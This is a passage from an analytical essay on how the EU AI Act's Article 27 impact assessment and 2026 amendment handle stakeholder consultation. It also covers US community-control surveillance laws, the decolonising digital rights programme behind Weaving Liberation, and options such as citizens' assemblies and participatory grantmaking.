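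Consultation remained in recital 96, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to this recital, deployers "could involve" representatives of the groups concerned, independent experts and civil society organisations, "where appropriate". Recitals help courts to interpret a law but create no duties. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory form of the assessment, interprets recital 96 as suggesting that stakeholders take part, which is about the strongest reading the text supports.

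The article also applies to fewer organisations than Parliament wanted. Parliament's version covered nearly all deployers of high-risk systems, but the final one covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to filter CVs usually falls outside it, and so doesn't have to carry out an assessment or speak to rejected applicants. The Spanish consumer federation CECU objected to the narrow scope and weak safeguards in its *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

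The lost duty may have been worth less than it looks, because a deployer could probably have met it by writing to an equality body and waiting six weeks. But the body would have known about the system before anyone used it, and under Article 27 it might not.

### The 2026 amendment

The campaigners had less time and less access when the EU amended the Act. The Commission collected comments on its plans for four weeks in September and October 2025 and published its proposal in November. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions "consultations of stakeholders" without saying who they were. It names the official bodies that gave opinions, including the EU's data protection authorities, the European Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions. It justifies the changes largely by citing missing standards, unprepared authorities and the burden on companies,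 especially small ones. The Advisory Forum started too late to advise on the amendment.

Not every change favoured companies. The amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The preamble explains that the non-consensual images harm women in particular. The wider permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias does not require any company to look for it.

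The amendment did not bring back the duty to consult, but it simplified the Article 27 assessment by letting deployers refer to or reuse parts of the assessment that data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data. This could unintentionally restore a little consultation, because organisations carrying out the data protection assessment must seek the views of the people concerned, again "where appropriate".

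Deployers must comply with Article 27 from 2 December 2027, using a questionnaire from the AI Office. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked the Commission to involve the public meaningfully in developing it. The AI Office wrote a draft with input from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and the Commission invited comments from anyone until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Only deployers could apply to a separate call, with a deadline of 4 December 2026, for volunteers to try the questionnaire on a real system.

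## Proposals for including the people left out

In her 2024 essay, Stefflbauer calls for technology companies to employ more people who have experienced oppression, and for laws against the use of AI for mass surveillance, because "diversity alone will not be enough". Neither proposal would change how the EU consults people or picks its advisers. She came a little closer to that subject when she helped to edit a collective plan for Europe's digital rights field (the organisations, lawyers, campaigners and funders that defend human rights in the use of technology).

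### Getting people hired

Stefflbauer writes that she has devoted her career to creating "pathways" into technology jobs, and FrauenLoop is the main one. A software tester who once lost a job because of a foreign degree can suggest that, before the company sells a CV filter, it check how the filter treats foreign degrees. But FrauenLoop prepares women for junior jobs, and junior staff rarely decide what a company sells or to whom.

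Seniority doesn't always help. Timnit Gebru, one of the critics Stefflbauer names, co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

Nani Jansen Reventlow, a lawyer, founded the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for court cases on digital rights. In *Decolonising Digital Rights* (2020), she pointed out that engineers build to specifications, so a diverse team can still produce a discriminatory system if the specifications lead to one. She wanted social scientists and affected communities to take part in design too.

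Hiring could still influence European rules indirectly. More than half of the known members of the committee that writes the AI Act's technical standards come from companies or consultancies, so a senior job in software is one of the few ways to join. Stefflbauer's network for experienced professionals, Techincolor.eu, may therefore help more than a beginners' course. However, a committee member whose employer pays for her time may find it hard to argue for tests that would cost the employer money.

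### Making the police ask first

Stefflbauer's examples of legislation are American. She praises local Community Control Over Police Surveillance laws, which were in effect in 18 communities when she wrote. Officials in 11 cities began the campaign for these laws with 17 national organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. By March 2026, 26 places had adopted such laws (ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*), and the ACLU of Georgia puts their combined population at nearly 18 million.

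San Francisco passed its version in 2019. A city department that wants a new surveillance tool must first write a report on its likely impact, including what data it would collect. A city technology committee uses the report to develop a policy for the tool and recommends whether to adopt it. Both documents go online at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the elected council, considers them. The board adopts the policy if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy will protect civil rights. The department must then report regularly on how it uses the tool. If a department breaks the law, anyone affected can sue after giving the city 30 days to correct the violation. In three places, courts can also exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking the rules, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the American criminal defence lawyers' group NACDL.

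These laws let government agencies use a tool once the council has approved it, but Stefflbauer writes as if they forbid face recognition, as outright bans do. Bans are separate and less common. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing in One Post* covers 16 local surveillance laws and lists only four places, including San Francisco, that had also banned face recognition to some extent.

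The laws have worked poorly in some cities. The San Francisco Controller's Office (2025), in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, found that 31 tools in use in 2019 still had no approved policy, although departments should have submitted policies for all of them by the end of that year. The police owned 22 of these tools. In March 2024 voters also let the police use new tools for up to a year before submitting a policy, and keep using them until the board approves one. In San Diego, community groups won a law after the city, without public review, installed streetlights that could be used for surveillance. The digital rights group EFF (2024) reports that the city never properly applied the law, and that in January 2024 the council exempted a long list of technologies.

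Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, saw "scant evidence" that such laws had been central to stopping any police technology, apart from the bans. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, he takes seriously the objection that a public vote makes surveillance look legitimate, but he would keep the laws because they reveal information that campaigners can use.

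The term "community control" also overstates residents' role in the San Francisco procedure. The city Controller's Office notes that the advisory board reviewing the paperwork consists of city employees. Residents can read the documents and press their elected supervisors, but they don't make the decisions. According to Southerland, only a handful of places have created an independent advisory body of community members.

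Even so, a European version would add to the AI Act, which sets general conditions for categories of systems but doesn't require an elected council to vote on each police purchase. In Germany the states run most of the police, so the vote would belong in a state parliament. People who live near a planned camera system could find out about it in time to object. But a law modelled on the American ones, which cover only public bodies, wouldn't help a job applicant if a private employer bought the CV filter.

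### A plan to decolonise the digital rights field

Digital rights campaigners, who might object on such people's behalf, have their own problem with exclusion. In 2019 the Digital Freedom Fund and EDRi began work on *decolonising* the European digital rights field, which means changing the structures of power, money and knowledge that campaigners trace to colonial rule. In her 2020 speech, Jansen Reventlow called the field a watchdog with "too many blind spots". She and her colleagues had talked to more than 30 people and organisations that were missing from its discussions. She did not want "token representation", which she said treated exclusion as a pipeline problem, as if the field only lacked suitable candidates. Training programmes such as FrauenLoop, for which Stefflbauer is best known, supply such candidates, so the process she joined began with doubts about that kind of remedy.

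The first gathering took place online in December 2020, and discussion continued at the Digital Freedom Fund's strategy meeting the next year. Laurence Meyer of the fund and Sarah Chander of EDRi wrote in *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (2021) that some participants at the strategy meeting said the main digital rights issue for many communities was getting a device, or the electricity to run it.

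The design phase ran from June 2021 to December 2022. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe programme*, it involved about 30 participants and about 24 organisations. The organisations included International Women* Space (IW*S), the Berlin group that also signed the 2022 statement on migration. IW*S's *Weaving Liberation* (2023) describes self-organised working groups, sessions in which participants taught one another, and plenary meetings. Funders also took part.

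An outline draft, *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe*, followed in April 2023. Meyer and Chander (2023) wrote it, and Stefflbauer was one of seven participants who reviewed and edited it with staff of the two host organisations. The draft is explicitly collective and doesn't show which passages she changed, so its proposals are not evidence of her personal views.

Under the plan, community groups would choose research questions, do the research and be paid for their time. The result could be a recording, a fanzine or "eventually nothing". One proposed study would trace the colonial roots of the field's funders and recommend how they could make reparations.

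An annual summer school would let racial, social and economic justice organisations set the agenda for digital rights work. Its participants would publish a manifesto for funders, policymakers and campaigners. For the migration statement, for example, an association of asylum seekers could have helped choose the demands before specialists turned them into amendments.

Funders, grantees and community experts would meet in a "learning and design lab" to change how foundations give out money. Foundations might offer applicants language help or let communities make some funding decisions. The plan also includes paid "movement doulas", people with experience in social justice work who would connect community groups with digital rights organisations. The name comes from the companions who support women through childbirth. People with technical skills would offer training and support to grassroots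 movements.

Meyer and Chander list six initial signs that power has shifted. Organisations would share decision-making, pay for emotional and care work, and decide collectively where money goes. They would also have ways to prevent and repair oppression, let communities' experience guide their work, and commit to building power "separately from oppressive institutions". The signs have no targets or baselines, so a foundation could claim progress after adding one activist to a committee. The draft does propose developing a fuller framework.

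### What Weaving Liberation has done

The final programme, *A Vision for Digital Justice Organising in Europe*, had a soft launch in Brussels in October 2023, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2023*. Weaving Liberation, founded in 2024 to carry out the programme, is still hosted by the fund but has had separate accounts since 2025 (*DFF Annual Report 2024*).

Its first retreat gathered about 60 people from different movements at a hotel in the mountains near Sarajevo. In the newsletter Distillations/Constellations, a participant's post titled *liberatory (digital) movement building* describes grief circles, a film about activists in the former Yugoslavia and a discussion of which reforms might strengthen the police. In May 2025 Weaving Liberation and the Digital Freedom Fund held a retreat in Portugal for lawyers who work with social movements, according to the Digital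 Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Its most concrete project is the Digital Justice Fund, which opened a call for applications in 2026. Applicants must be based in Europe and have an average annual budget of at most €500,000 and no more than ten paid staff, according to *Digital Justice Fund 2026*, a notice from STGM, a Turkish civil society support centre. People directly affected by an issue must help lead the group's work on it. Unregistered groups can apply, which matters to people who can't easily set up a formal association. The money can pay for campaigning, court cases and community technology. A "peer circle" of people who have experienced the harms, or are close to those who have, makes the decisions (Civic Tech Guide's *Digital Justice Fund* (2026)).

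Weaving Liberation itself depends on large foundations. Luminate's *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* lists $268,800 for its convening work in 2023 and $400,000 for the Digital Justice Fund in 2025. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to Weaving Liberation* (2025) records another $200,000 over two years. Luminate's money comes from the founder of eBay, so a technology fortune helps pay for resistance to harmful technology. The peer circle can decide who receives a grant, but the fund's existence still depends on the foundations.

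### Whether to seek a seat at all

The draft would reform campaign groups and their funders, but it would not give anyone a seat on the AI Act's Advisory Forum or require employers to consult job applicants. Its commitment to building power outside "oppressive institutions" is even a reason not to seek such seats, because a critic who joins an official body may make its decisions look more legitimate without changing them. The draft doesn't name these institutions. Police forces and border agencies are obvious candidates, but some participants might also include the Commission.

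In Alliance magazine, Meyer later complained that the fragmented field leaves civil society "amending in the margins" of big technology companies' plans. The AI Act's history partly supports her, since campaigners spent years on amendments and lost many of them in the final talks. But the amendments also brought gains, such as the high-risk duties for systems that identify people at borders.

Reforming campaign groups can still affect lawmaking, because they are one of the main ways for people without a company or ministry behind them to reach policymakers in Brussels. The European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database* credits its grantees with bringing migrants, autistic people and sex workers into the debate on AI policy. The fund is praising its own grantees, but the many community groups that signed the 2022 migration statement lend the claim some support. If community groups set the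 agenda earlier, the demands that reach Parliament could change.

The two approaches are partly compatible. The summer school's manifesto was meant partly for policymakers, and a movement with its own money and members can leave a consultation that isn't making progress. The approaches conflict when a community wants something that no amendment can achieve. In 2021 Meyer and Chander hoped governments would defund surveillance technology aimed at racialised communities. A lobbyist working on the AI Act could ask for a ban or stricter conditions, but couldn't secure defunding through the Act because it doesn't set police budgets.

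### Whether someone in the room speaks for a community

Giving someone a seat on an official body or a job in a campaign group raises the question of whom that person represents. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls it *elite capture* when a group's better-off members gain control of efforts meant to benefit the whole group. In his 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he argues that schooling, hiring and border controls already determine who can get into the room. Deferring to the one Black person present may therefore do little for Black people who could never get in.

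Stefflbauer is a fair example of the difficulty of speaking for people who are left out. She has a Harvard doctorate and has held senior jobs in the technology industry, while many of her students came to Germany as refugees. She can pass on what they tell her, but they did not elect her, and an official who invited her could not assume that she shared their views.

Táíwò doesn't dismiss experience as a source of knowledge. He wants people to build institutions that get results. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents complained about their tap water while officials insisted it was safe. The residents worked with scientists who measured the lead in the water. Their success depended more on evidence and organisation than on having a resident on a committee.

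There is also a good case for descriptive representation, in which representatives share the experience of the group they represent. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that it helps most when a group has reason to distrust those in power, or when an issue is so new that nobody has settled positions on it. Such representatives are then more likely to react as the group's members would. Both conditions apply to AI and racialised communities in Europe. The second applies because politicians can't promise voters a position on a use of AI that nobody has thought of yet.

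Some of the best evidence comes from India, where a law reserved the leadership of a third of village councils, chosen at random, for women. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied 265 councils and reported in 2004 that those led by women invested more in what local women had asked for, such as drinking water. So a leader's sex can change decisions even when nobody checks whether she is typical of the village's women. But these women controlled budgets, whereas members of the Advisory Forum can only advise.

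### Drawing lots and paying for advice

A *citizens' assembly* avoids some of this filtering by choosing ordinary people at random, giving them time to hear experts and asking them for recommendations. The Bundestag set one up on food policy in 2023. Organisers invited about 20,000 people from residents' registers, which include foreigners, and roughly one in nine volunteered. A computer selected 160 of them to match the population by age, sex, education, region and size of town. It also matched the share of vegetarians and vegans, but not the share of people with a migration background. Members received €100 for each day they attended in person. Their first recommendation was a free lunch for every child. The Bundestag had not enacted it when the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024.

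Another weakness of a lottery is that it gives small groups few seats. If Black people are 1.2% of Germany's population, a purely random assembly of 160 would have about two Black members on average, and none about one time in seven. Two members could inform the others but not outvote them. An assembly is better suited to finding out what the whole public would accept, such as whether the police should use live face recognition at all.

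*Paid consultation* can involve affected communities directly. For example, a public authority could pay thirty people whom a benefits program had wrongly flagged to explain what happened and comment on the program's replacement. Pay matters because a company's lobbyist already earns a salary for commenting, while a cleaner may lose a shift to do it. Meyer and Chander offered to compensate the people they consulted on their draft. The weakness is that the authority chooses whom to pay and can ignore what they say.

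The Digital Freedom Fund has tried going further by letting outsiders decide which projects to fund. In November 2024 it invited people to join the group that would decide, and it picked ten from about 40 applicants (Digital Freedom Fund). The group began with research grants in 2025 and later took on decisions about funding for court cases too. In two evaluations that year, its members overwhelmingly said the arrangement was working and that they wanted to continue, according to the Digital Freedom Fund.

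In 2025, 15 of the fund's 24 grants went to organisations it had not supported before. The year before, when staff still made the recommendations, the fund supported 25 projects and 13 organisations received their first grant. The difference is too small to credit to the new group, which didn't decide every grant in 2025. One member, Paige Collings, described the group as coming from "the broad digital rights field", so decisions moved away from the fund's staff but not necessarily to people outside that field.
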